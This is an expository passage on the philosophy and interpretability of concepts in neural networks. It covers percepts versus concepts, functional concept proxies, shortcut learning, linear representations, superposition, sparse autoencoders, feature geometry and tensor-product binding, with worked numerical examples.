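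Language models support the theory that human concepts are vectors by showing that vectors can do much of what people do with concepts. But even if the theory is right, the vectors in a network need not be concepts. The theory also rules out very little, because vectors can represent prototypes, definitions, theories and computer programs, so most of the explanation has to come from the calculations performed on them. Piantadosi and colleagues admit that no model yet captures the whole range of human concepts. They say the models of 2024 struggled with causal reasoning and analogy, and failed at some simple tasks while doing well at minor variants of them.

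### Percepts and concepts

In 2017 the writer Sarah Constantin argued that deep networks probably learn something less than concepts. She distinguished concepts from percepts. A percept is a cluster of data points that are similar by some measure, such as all the images close to a stick figure when compared pixel by pixel. A concept must still apply when the form of the data changes. A black-and-white picture of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 4,096 numbers. If engineers switch to pictures of 128 by 128 pixels, each becomes a list of 16,384 numbers, and the old cluster of pictures of men no longer exists. Anyone with the concept MAN can still apply it, but a system that had only the cluster would need some way to ensure that a new cluster picked out the same men.

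Constantin thought this mattered for logic as well as for vision. To reason from "all men are mortal", a system needs a stable way to decide what counts as a man. She doubted that networks would find one unless researchers first worked out how concepts operate. She thought the success of image recognition was consistent with this, because researchers had built their knowledge of images into the design of convolutional networks. She predicted that if anyone developed human-level AI within about a century, it would take a conceptual breakthrough and not just larger versions of existing systems.

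Someone replied online by asking what a network would have to do to surprise a person who held this view, and offered two results as candidates. In one, researchers took an image generator's vectors for faces and subtracted the average for faces without glasses from the average for faces with glasses. Adding the difference to the vector for a new face put glasses on it and left the rest of the face unchanged. In the other, OpenAI trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found that a single unit tracked whether a review was favourable, although the network had not been trained to detect this.

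Both results show that a network can pick out something more abstract than similarity between pixels or letters. For example, "superb" and "couldn't put it down" are not similar as strings. But neither result quite meets Constantin's condition, because the form of the data stayed the same throughout.

CLIP, a later system that OpenAI released in 2021, comes closer. It places pictures and text in one similarity space, so a photograph of a dog lands near the words "a photo of a dog". Going from pixels to words is a far bigger change of form than going from small pictures to large ones. CLIP learned from captioned pictures, so people had supplied the connection between the two forms, but people also supply it when they name things for children.

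The systems of 2025 and 2026 count against some of what Constantin suspected. By 2025, programs based on language models were writing mathematical proofs in formal languages with exact rules for "all" and "some", and a separate program checked every step. This is good evidence that networks can learn to handle general statements before anyone has a complete theory of concepts. It is weaker evidence that they can identify the objects in a scene, because a formal proof starts from objects that someone has already defined. Gemini 4 Argon's success in Ogata and colleagues' test adds a little evidence that they can, because the new categories came from pictures, though the model's instructions gave it some guidance.

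Her main prediction is still open, since people disagree about what would count as human-level AI. She was right that progress would need at least some new designs. The transformer appeared later in 2017, though it would probably count as a minor advance on her list, as convolutional networks did. Much of the progress since has come from making transformers larger and training them in new ways. This is roughly the approach she thought would fall short, and it has achieved much more than she expected.

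### Stand-ins for concepts

Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, takes a position between these two. He sets a low standard for having a concept, because a demanding one would exclude networks automatically. His example is Alex, a parrot that could tell Irene Pepperberg whether two objects were the same or different in colour or in shape, even when the test included new colours. Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels concluded that an animal with the concept RED must also have a contrasting concept of the same kind, such as GREEN. They also required at least two concepts of another kind, such as ROUND and SQUARE, that the animal can combine with either colour. Boge adds that a concept must be stable enough to use again and open to revision.

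He argues that networks develop functional concept proxies instead. A proxy has the same causal role as a concept in a certain set of tasks, but not in at least one task outside that set. He compares it to a person who stands in for a colleague in one company decision without taking over the rest of the colleague's job.

There is good evidence that parts of a network can play such a role. David Bau and colleagues identified units in an image generator that were active where it drew trees, and when they set those units to zero, it drew fewer trees. In particle physics, Spencer Chang and colleagues trained a network to pick out collisions that had produced a new particle. They gave it only basic measurements, not the particle's mass, which physicists calculate from those measurements and which separates the two kinds of collision much better. The researchers then weighted the data to make every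 mass equally common. For example, if 300 collisions gave one mass and 100 gave another, they would count each collision in the first group as 1/300 and each in the second as 1/100. In the simpler of two cases, the network then did no better than guessing, so its success had depended on information about mass.

Raban Iten and colleagues found such information inside a network. They trained the network to predict a pendulum's position from its earlier positions, and made it compress the data into three units. One unit came to track how quickly friction slows the pendulum, another tracked the strength of the force pulling it back, and the third hardly responded.

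Boge denies that the physics network has the concept MASS, because it probably has nothing that corresponds to PARTICLE or COLLISION. His objection to the image generator is different. Some of its units produced greyish-violet smudges, and Bau and colleagues improved the pictures by switching those units off. Boge argues that if the generator treats smudges as parts of a bedroom just as it does beds, we have no reason to think that beds mean anything to it, and that it has only learned which pixels tend to go together.

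The objection about mass is stronger than the one about smudges. A system can have some states with content and others that are only faults. People with specks drifting across their vision still have the concept BED, and the units for trees worked regardless of what the units for smudges did. But a network that uses mass only to sort collisions cannot do most of what a physicist can do with the concept.

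Boge also argues that training towards a single objective prevents a network from enriching its concepts, as a student can when starting a course on epigenetics knowing only that the word sounds like "genetics". This seems less convincing for current language models, which can take in a description of an unfamiliar thing and immediately use it to answer questions. Boge expected that systems combining text with other kinds of input might make talk of real concepts more reasonable. His definition also doesn't specify how many tasks a proxy has to master before it counts as a concept. For example, the listener who has only heard about yuzus has the concept but would fail at many of a grower's tasks.

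### How the answer depends on the theory

In *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, Otsuka (2024) sorts theories of concepts into four families and matches each with a type of computer model. His comparison helps explain why the writers above reach different answers, though he takes no position on whether machines think as people do.

| Approach | What a concept is | A matching type of model |
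|---|---|---|
| Abstractionist | The properties that all members of a category share and nothing else does | Hierarchies of terms in early expert systems |
| Similarity | A cluster of points in a similarity space | Word embeddings |
| Functional | A rule for which features can occur together | Generators that turn one face smoothly into another |
| Invariance | What stays the same when a thing changes in certain ways | Convolutional networks |

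On the abstractionist view, a network that sorts chairs by their position in a similarity space has no concept of a chair because it has no definition of one, but most people don't have a definition either. The similarity view sets a much lower standard, which almost any successful classifier would meet, and it would count Constantin's percepts as concepts.

The functional view goes back to the nineteenth-century philosopher Hermann Lotze, who complained that if we could form concepts simply by removing differences, cherries and raw meat would give us the concept RED JUICY FOOD. He thought that the features of a real concept constrain one another. For example, an animal's way of breathing has to suit its way of moving. Some image generators seem to learn such constraints. They can change a face with glasses into one without glasses in small steps, and every picture along the way still looks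 like a face. If they had learned only a list of separate features, we would expect many of the pictures in between to show impossible combinations.

We can state the invariance view exactly. Let x be an input, g a change to it, and φ the function that turns inputs into representations. Then φ is invariant under g if

φ(g(x)) = φ(x).

The dimension that separated the As from the Bs in the earlier example, z = x² + y², is invariant under rotation about the origin but not under translation. Rotating the point (3, 4) by 90° gives (−4, 3), and z is still 25. Moving (3, 4) one unit to the right gives (4, 4), and z becomes 32. So when we say that a representation survives change, we need to specify which changes.

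Buckner's and Constantin's views are more similar than they seem, since both expect a concept to stay the same while something else varies. For Buckner, what varies is position, angle and size, and his networks handle many of these changes. Constantin asks for more, since she wants concepts to stay the same even when the world is recorded in a new way. Boge, by contrast, cares more about how a representation connects with others than about which changes leave it unaffected.

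### Comparing networks with people

In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Charles Lovering and Ellie Pavlick (2022) tried to replace the general question with tests based on Fodor's unusually demanding criteria for concepts. They asked whether a network's representations are connected to the right features of the input, whether it keeps different concepts separate, whether it can reuse them, and whether they play the right part in causing its answers. Several types of network did well on the first three criteria in a simple visual task. The results on causation were inconclusive, and Lovering and Pavlick thought that researchers would need better methods for examining a network's internal states to settle the matter.

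In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Chen Shani and colleagues (2025) compared the embeddings in a range of language models with classic data on how people categorize things. The models' broad categories matched people's fairly well, but the match was much worse for finer distinctions within a category, such as how typical a robin is of birds. This is a problem for the idea that distance between vectors explains typicality, at least for vectors from current language models.

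Shani and colleagues also found that the models compress information more aggressively than people do. Any category saves space by ignoring differences. Someone who remembers a robin and a penguin only as birds has less to store but can no longer say which one flies. The models' categories were more efficient than people's when judged only by how well they balance saved space against lost detail. That doesn't make them better, because people may need the extra detail for purposes the measure leaves out.

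### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A network can pass a sorting test by relying on an accidental pattern in the pictures, as the classifier in the earlier example did when it identified wolves by the snow. This weakness of sorting tests is named after Clever Hans, a horse in the early twentieth century that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, until an investigation showed that he was responding to slight cues from the people around him. Researchers call this kind of success in networks shortcut learning. A shortcut works as long as the test pictures share the accidental pattern of the training pictures, and fails when the pattern changes.

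Tiny changes to a picture can reveal that a network relies on something people would ignore. In a famous example, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues gave GoogLeNet a picture of a panda, which it classified correctly. They then added noise too faint for people to notice, and the network called it a gibbon with even greater confidence. A calculation with invented numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose that a score depends on 100,000 pixel values, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. If we change every value by just 0.005, always in the direction that raises the score, the total rises by

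100,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 5.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by less than 0.02. The noise has to fit the network's weights to have a large effect, so ordinary camera noise rarely has one.

Boge takes such failures as further evidence that networks have only proxies. He compares the network to a police officer who fails to stop a wanted man wearing a little make-up. Training on altered pictures helps against alterations of the same type, but Boge cites work by Daniel Kang and colleagues in which networks trained this way still failed on pictures with simulated snow or fog. Heavier snow did not always cause more mistakes, though it made the objects harder for people to see.

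Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, whose research Otsuka mentions, instead trace these failures to complex patterns that people cannot perceive but that do help to predict the right label. If so, the network has learned something real about pandas, though not what we would have chosen. Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone found that people can often predict which wrong label a network will give to an altered picture, so the mistakes are not always as strange as they seem. Buckner adds that a model of perception need not match people's responses to pictures that would never occur naturally. This may be a fair defence of networks as models of the brain, but networks also take shortcuts, such as relying on snow, with natural pictures.

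Shortcut learning shows that a system can sort things correctly without having the relevant concept, but not that networks never learn concepts. People take shortcuts too. A student who always picks the longest answer in a multiple-choice test may still understand other subjects well. Most of the experiments that Boge describes tested image classifiers from before 2020, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models. But high scores on familiar data still cannot rule out a shortcut.

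### Real but uneven understanding

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) tries to explain why the best systems can outperform people at some difficult tasks and fail badly at others that people find easy. He thinks that understanding comes in degrees, and that there is something real behind both the view that the successes show these systems must understand and the view that the failures show they can't. On his account, a system understands a property of something if it has an internal model that captures real regularities, is connected to the thing by stable links, and supports reliable predictions. A regularity is real in this sense if we can describe it more briefly than by listing all the data, and can use the description to predict better than chance.

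Networks can meet these conditions. In a small demonstration, Freeborn trained one with 697 adjustable numbers to reproduce a curved surface from 262,144 points. It had far too few numbers to store each point separately, so it must have compressed the data. But larger networks have room to memorise. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that standard image networks could learn completely random labels for their training pictures, yet the same networks did well on new pictures when trained with real labels. So even a network that could have memorised all its training data may learn something more general.

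Freeborn's explanation for the failures is what he calls the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis. A network's knowledge typically consists of many pieces that are each reliable in a limited area, not a few principles that apply everywhere, and the pieces often don't match the natural variables of the subject. The function max(0, z) from the first section makes it easy to see how this could happen. A network of simple units that all use it can only produce a surface made of flat pieces. Suppose that three units learn to square numbers from the examples 0, 1, 2 and 3:

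f(x) = max(0, x) + 2 max(0, x − 1) + 2 max(0, x − 2).

This correctly gives 0, 1, 4 and 9. It is also nearly right between the examples, giving 2.5 for the square of 1.5, which is 2.25. But it gives 44 for the square of 10, and 0 for the square of −1. Someone who tried only numbers between 0 and 3 might conclude that the network had the concept SQUARE, and someone who started with 10 might conclude that it had learned nothing. More units would extend the range in which the answers are good, but the network would still end in a straight piece, along which the error would grow without limit.

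## The form a learned concept takes inside a network

If a network can tell French from English, its activity must differ between the two. Researchers seldom find the simplest arrangement, a single unit that responds only to French. Many now start from the linear representation hypothesis, under which a concept is a direction in the space of a layer's activity. A direction can involve many units at once, just as north-east on a map combines north and east. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers that used the hypothesis's name in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

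### Finding a direction, reading it and adding it

Suppose a layer has only two units, and its average activity is (2, 1) for English sentences and (5, 5) for their French translations. The difference between the averages is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction from English to French, d = (0.6, 0.8). To measure how French a new sentence is, we project its activity onto d by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The result is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 for the English average, 7 for the French average, and 4.8 for a new sentence at (4, 3), which is slightly nearer the French end. To test the direction, we can add a multiple of d to the activity in the middle of a calculation and see whether the network continues in French. Researchers call this steering, and they used the same method to put glasses on a generated face.

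The idea became popular through analogies between words. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and his colleagues reported that the embedding of "king", minus that of "man", plus that of "woman", lands near "queen", as if one direction ran from male words to female ones. A program can answer "a is to b as c is to what?" by computing b − a + c and choosing the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the result. According to Lee and colleagues, embeddings from a program called GloVe scored 75 per cent on one analogy test but less than 30 per cent on a larger one with more varied relations. Researchers also usually exclude the three words in the question as answers, and without that rule the nearest word is often one of them.

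Later language models are uneven in a similar way. One linear formula can turn a model's representation of a country into that of its capital, but no such formula works well for companies and their chief executives, though the models can correctly name both capitals and chief executives. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that such a formula tends to work when the two names often occur together in the training text.

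The direction between pairs of words, the direction that a probe reads and the direction that changes the output could all be different. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, worked out how they are related. They treat a concept as anything that can vary while everything else stays the same, and pin it down with pairs such as "king" and "queen". Their argument starts from the last step of a language model, which turns the text so far into a vector λ and gives each possible next word y a vector γ(y). The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ · γ(y)), so

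log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king)).

Suppose the difference in brackets points in the same direction for "woman" and "man", "aunt" and "uncle", and every other such pair. Projecting λ onto that direction then measures how strongly the model favours the female word in any pair. A probe for this preference should therefore use the same direction that separates the words.

Steering has a stricter requirement. The vector we add should favour "queen" over "king" without also favouring "reine", the French word, over "queen". It must therefore be perpendicular to the direction from English to French, and the difference between "queen" and "king" may not be. Park and colleagues solve this by measuring angles differently. Nothing in training singles out the ordinary way. If we doubled the first number in every γ and halved the first number in every λ, the model would make exactly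 the same predictions, but the angles between words would change. They looked for a measure under which concepts that can vary independently, such as sex and language, are at right angles, and proved that the same direction then serves for both reading and steering. They estimated it from the spread of the word vectors:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v.

In effect, this rescales the space until the words vary equally in every direction.

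They tested the theory on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion adjustable numbers. For each concept, they averaged the differences between paired words, leaving out one pair, and checked whether the difference for that pair pointed the same way. The pairs agreed far better than random pairs of words did for every concept except the relation between a thing and its parts. The direction from French to Spanish also separated Wikipedia passages in the two languages, while the direction from male to female did not. To test steering, they used a context that began "Long live the", which the model was most likely to continue with "king". A small push in the female direction made "Queen" the most likely next word, and a push three times as large moved "king" out of the top five.

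The proofs apply only to the last layer, as do those in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024), which show that learning to predict the next word favours linear directions. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments usually find the clearest directions in the middle layers, where neither theory applies. The right angles are also limited evidence, because two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4096, or 1/64, so almost any two concepts will seem independent. The steering results support the hypothesis more strongly, since adding a random direction would not turn kings into queens.

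### Why one unit responds to many things

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic popularised an explanation they called superposition. A layer with n units has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore represent more features than it has units if their directions overlap slightly.

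We can fit three features into two units by spacing their directions evenly round a circle:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the three projections are 2, −1 and −1. The function max(0, z) turns the negative ones into 0, so all three strengths are recovered exactly. If the first two features are both present with strength 2, their projections are only 1 each, half the correct value. The arrangement therefore works well as long as the features rarely occur together, and most features are rare. Few sentences involve yuzus, and even fewer involve both yuzus and the Golden Gate Bridge. Someone who recorded only the first unit would find that all three features affect it, and might conclude that it represented nothing in particular.

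Overlap also distorts measurement when directions point roughly the same way. Suppose that d₁ and d₂ have length 1 and a cosine of 0.6, and that the activity is x = 2d₁ + 3d₂. The projections are

x · d₁ = 2 + 3 × 0.6 = 3.8 and x · d₂ = 2 × 0.6 + 3 = 4.2,

instead of 2 and 3. Even if the first feature were absent, 3d₂ alone would read 1.8 on d₁. We can correct the readings if we know both directions. The true amounts satisfy f₁ + 0.6f₂ = 3.8 and 0.6f₁ + f₂ = 4.2, which gives f₁ = (3.8 − 0.6 × 4.2) / 0.64 = 2 and then f₂ = 3. But anyone who measures a new item against one known standard at a time will pick up some of everything that overlaps with it.

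The cosine of 0.6 depends on how we measure angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that "linear" covers several claims, and that different claims remain true under different changes to the space. If we stretched the space tenfold at right angles to d₁, the cosine would fall to about 0.07, but x would still be twice the first vector plus three times the second. It is therefore safer to report the amounts in a sum than the angles between its parts.

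### Rewriting activity as a sum

In a real network nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to find them by rewriting each pattern of activity as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, the d's are the entries of a dictionary that the autoencoder learns, and the f's are amounts, nearly all of them zero for any given input. The autoencoder computes the amounts with f = σ(Wx + c), where W and c are learned numbers and σ removes negative or small values. Training reduces

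|x − x̂|² + λS(f),

where x̂ is the rebuilt activity, S(f) is a penalty for using many entries or large amounts, and λ (here just a number) sets how much the penalty counts. The weights in W are separate from the directions in the dictionary, so the autoencoder can learn corrections for overlap like the one we have just made. No one tells it what to look for. Afterwards researchers read the texts on which an entry is active and give it a name.

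The best-known entry comes from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues found that this entry responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and that amplifying it steered the model's answers towards the bridge. Results like this encouraged the hope that a large enough dictionary would list each of a network's true features once, and that none of them could be broken down further. Such a list would be the closest thing in a machine to Leibniz's alphabet of human thoughts.

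Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that the list changes with the size of the dictionary. They trained eight autoencoders, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. Each used about 35 to 44 entries at a time. They then moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some entries improved the smaller dictionary's reconstructions, so it had been missing something. For example, 657 of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close match in the dictionary half its size. Other entries made the reconstructions worse unless the researchers first removed similar entries from the smaller dictionary.

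Larger dictionaries also contain finer versions of old entries. For example, an entry for text in a code called base64 can split into separate entries for letters, digits and encoded text. Entries sometimes merge instead. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six entries can describe all nine combinations, but each combination needs two of them. With nine entries, each combination needs only one, so the penalty favours an entry for blue squares over separate entries for blue and square.

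To test whether large dictionaries contain such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder to rebuild each of the 49,152 entries in one dictionary from a stock of 2,304 simpler ones, using about four at a time. The pieces of the Albert Einstein entry included scientists, famous people, German, astronomy and words that start with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of the pieces picked the right entry from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

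The autoencoder, rather than the network, may have combined SCIENTIST and FAMOUS PERSON into EINSTEIN, because the penalty encourages it to merge features. The simpler entries also accounted for only about 55 per cent of the variation among the larger dictionary's entries, and the capital E belongs to Einstein's name rather than to any concept of the man.

Williams and colleagues see no problem with the units changing with the size of the dictionary. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without insisting that only one of these is the real set of parts, and the best way to divide up a network may likewise depend on what we want to explain. This view is reasonable for someone who wants to predict or control a model, but harder to accept for anyone who hopes to find a network's primitive concepts, because an entry that looks primitive in one dictionary can be a combination of entries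 in another.

### Finding a feature and showing that the network uses it

A probe's success depends on which feature we test for. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move were right 99 per cent of the time. The network represented pieces as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white, which makes sense because it has to predict moves for both sides.

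Even a perfect probe may read something that the network does not use, a problem that also arises in the debate over probes for truth. Lee and colleagues therefore separate the claim that a feature is linearly readable from the claim that the network uses it. They want each claim to specify the model, layer, feature and data, because a result for one combination may not hold for another.

Autoencoders face a similar objection. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained them on transformers with random weights, and the entries scored about as high on automated ratings of interpretability as those from trained models. The random networks had learned no concepts, but even random arithmetic preserves some of the patterns in text, so an entry may respond neatly to a word because the word is in the input. An interpretable entry is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the network has learned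 a concept.

To answer both objections, researchers change the activity and watch what the network does. In the two-unit example, an English sentence reads 2 on the direction d and a French one reads 7. If h is the activity for the English sentence and s the activity for the French one, we can replace h with

h + ((s − h) · d) d.

The English sentence now has a value of 7 along d, and everything at right angles to d is unchanged. If the network uses d to represent the language, it should continue in French and stay on the same subject. A push of the same size in a random direction should not have this effect. The bridge entry in Claude passes a simpler version of the test, because turning it up changed the answers in the way we would expect from its name. An entry from an untrained network is very unlikely to pass, because such a network gives no sensible answers to change.

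These tests can still mislead if they use the wrong vector, because the best direction for reading a feature may not be the best one for changing it. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) started with the caption "a photo of one cat" in a model that matches captions to pictures, and added a probe's direction from cat to dog. Part of the way along, the best match was a picture of a cat and a dog together. They avoided this by changing the probability-weighted average of the output vectors instead of the activity itself. They proved that, if a good probe exists, this method disturbs other concepts as little as possible. Yao and colleagues give another example, from work on the direction that makes chat models refuse requests. The vector's length matters when researchers add it, but only the line it lies on matters when they remove it. Both interventions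 worked, but they support slightly different claims.

### Regions and circles

Directions suit concepts that have an opposite or vary by degree. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, by Park et al., extends the theory to concepts such as ANIMAL, which have no natural opposite. Park et al. represent a feature such as being an animal as a vector with a definite length, and a set of categories as a polytope, a flat-sided shape like a triangle or a pyramid. They tested the theory on more than 900 concepts in two families of language models. Polytopes are convex, like the regions in Gärdenfors's conceptual spaces. However, a post on the forum LessWrong, *intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, disputes both this work and the earlier theory, arguing that right angles and polytopes also appear where the theory gives no reason to expect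 them.

The benchmark *MAxBench* (2026) includes a useful standard for comparing forms. Ideally, we could recover everything about a concept from its representation, and nothing else. A single direction cannot capture everything about the days of the week, because they repeat in a cycle. If adding a vector v always moved us forward one day, adding it seven times would return us to the starting point. Then 7v = 0, so v = 0, and every day would be in the same place.

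A circle solves the problem for weekdays, because seven equal turns lead back to the start. Joshua Engels and colleagues found circles for weekdays and months in several language models (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024). This refutes the strong linear hypothesis, that every feature is a direction. The weak version, that some features are directions, is hard to refute because its defenders can always say that a counterexample was not one of the features they meant.

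The circle probably comes from the text. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months occur together depends only on how far apart they are in the year. Every month is therefore related to its neighbours in the same way, and they prove that word embeddings trained on such counts will reflect this symmetry. The circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, presumably because words for weather and holidays also follow the calendar. This is good evidence for the measuring view, since comparisons between words are enough to recover the order of the year.

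But if the text alone can produce a circle, finding one does not show that a model uses it. Engels and colleagues gave models sums such as "Two days from Monday is", and took the results as evidence that some of them calculate with the circle. GPT-2 also had circles, but it could not do the sums. In 2026 Sheridan Feucht and colleagues reported that the language model Llama answers questions of this kind with ordinary base-10 addition. Engels and colleagues had also studied Llama, so it is unclear how much the circle contributes to the calculation.

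A circle also suggests that the points between Monday and Tuesday mean something, such as late on Monday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this, mainly on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted it about as far. The researchers then had the model predict a train's departure time. Pushing the day halfway to its neighbour along the circle changed the prediction by about a minute at most, while an equally strong push off the circle changed it by one to two hours.

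When a sentence expressed doubt between two days, as in "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activity stayed in line with one of the days and moved towards the centre of the circle, which left the gaps between days empty again. When Gupta and colleagues moved the activity round the circle in equal steps at an early layer, the output hardly changed near each day but changed quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

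Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier found smooth changes when they steered round the same ring near the output, where few layers remain to sharpen the difference between one day and the next. The two results are therefore compatible, but steering at the early layer is better evidence of how the model represents days.

### Continuous curves

There are only seven days, so a model unsurprisingly keeps them separate. Colours and temperatures vary continuously, so a curve may describe them better. Usha Bhalla and colleagues, in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), moved a model's activity along fitted curves and found that its colour names and temperature descriptions changed smoothly. ("Manifold" is the general term for a curve, a surface or a similar shape with more dimensions.) The weekday results make these tests worth repeating at early layers.

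Networks also appear to use some curves in calculations. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) examines how a language model keeps a count to decide where to break a line of text. The count lies on a curve that bends through several dimensions, though a single number is enough to give a position along it. The curve is a compromise between a straight line, which would need only one dimension but would put many counts close together, and a separate dimension for every count, which would take up too much space. The same activity can sometimes be described equally well by a dictionary of separate features, each active over part of the range.

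Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, found that such shapes stay much the same across models of different families and sizes, but change with the context. The change with context makes it harder to treat any of them as a fixed scale.

### Measuring and combining

The natural way to measure position on a curve is along it, and straight-line distance can mislead. Thursday is three times as far from Monday as Tuesday is in the calendar, but if the days are evenly spaced on a circle, it is only about 2.2 times as far in a straight line. Concepts on a curve also combine differently. Adding two days to Monday means moving two sevenths of the way around the circle, whereas averaging Monday and Thursday gives a point near the centre that represents no day. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Raphaël Sarfati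 and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that steering has to follow the curve to control a model well.

If a concept is a region, we can measure whether an item falls inside it and how far the item is from the edge or the centre. Two regions combine by overlapping, as the ranges for SOUR and CITRUS did, so PET FISH is as awkward for regions as it was for ranges.

When concepts are directions, we measure how much of a concept is present, after correcting for overlap, and combine concepts by adding. The meaning of a sum or an average depends on what the network does with it next. Suppose the next word in one context is "Paris" with probability 0.81, "Berlin" with 0.01 and "the" with 0.18, and another context swaps the figures for the two cities. If we average the two context vectors, the formula for P(y) makes each new probability proportional to the square root of the product of the old ones.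 This is √(0.81 × 0.01) = 0.09 for each city and 0.18 for "the". Dividing by the total, 0.36, gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Averaging the vectors favours the word that suits both contexts, so Park and colleagues compare it to "and". In their experiments, the average of "a black dog" and "a white dog" favoured a picture of a black-and-white dog. Averaging the probabilities of the three words instead gives 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18, which is more like "or" because words that suit either context stay likely.

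Averaging the two vectors is a sensible way to combine the two descriptions, and nobody had to give the model a rule for it. But the average is the same in either order, so it cannot distinguish a houseboat from a boathouse.

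## Whether networks combine concepts by structure

Sentences raise the same problem as "houseboat" and "boathouse". A network that represents a sentence by adding up the word vectors gets the same total for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn posed the standard challenge in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), where they argued that minds combine representations by structure and that neural networks, as such, do not.

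Fodor and Pylyshyn start their argument from the fact that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. The ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think related ones, a property they called systematicity. A tourist with a phrase book, by contrast, may be able to say "The waiter is calling the doctor" in Polish without being able to say "The doctor is calling the waiter". Systematicity was a safer premise than the claim that people can think an unlimited number of thoughts, since nobody lives long enough to think more than a limited number.

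If thoughts have parts, systematicity is easy to explain, because a mind that can combine JOHN, LOVE and MARY to think that John loves Mary can also combine them to think that Mary loves John. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) say in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* that this explanation requires representations whose parts are arranged in some way, and operations that depend on the arrangement. For example, a single rule takes us from "A and B" to "A", whatever A and B are about. In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, units were related only by activating one another. Such a network could have a unit for John loving Mary and none for Mary loving John. The theory that minds are networks therefore doesn't explain why no mind can think one of these thoughts but not the other.

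Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave like a symbol system. But they thought it would then be only the hardware on which the symbols run, and psychologists would learn nothing about thought from it. McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, presents this as a dilemma. A network theory is inadequate if it can't explain systematicity, but if it does so by having the network implement a language of thought, a system of sentence-like inner representations, it is not an alternative to the language-of-thought theory.

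### Binding names to roles

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky showed how vectors can carry an arrangement as well as the parts. Suppose that JOHN is (1, 2) and MARY is (3, 1). Adding them gives (4, 3) for both sentences. Smolensky first binds each name to its role by taking their tensor product, which multiplies every number in the name by every number in the role and sets out the results as a matrix. Let the role of lover be (1, 0) and the role of loved be (0, 1). JOHN as lover then has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), and MARY as loved has the rows (0, 3) and (0, 1). Adding the two matrices gives

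John loves Mary: rows (1, 3) and (2, 1).

If the two names exchange roles, the result is

Mary loves John: rows (3, 1) and (1, 2).

To find the lover in the first sentence, we multiply each row by the lover role, entry by entry, and add the products. The first row gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1 and the second gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, so the answer is (1, 2), or JOHN. The loved role gives (3, 1), or MARY, in the same way. The verb would need a role too, but we leave it out to keep the matrices small. A new name such as BILL needs only one vector to fill either role, so a system that works like this will be systematic.

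The names are easy to spot here because each is a column of the matrix, but other roles can mix the names together. If the lover role is (1, 1) and the loved role is (1, −1), "John loves Mary" has the rows (4, −2) and (3, 1), and neither column is a name. Multiplying the rows by (1, 1) gives (2, 4), which is twice JOHN, and dividing by 2, the squared length of the role, recovers JOHN exactly. The method works as long as no role is a combination of the others, though roles that aren't at right angles need a correction like the one for overlapping features.

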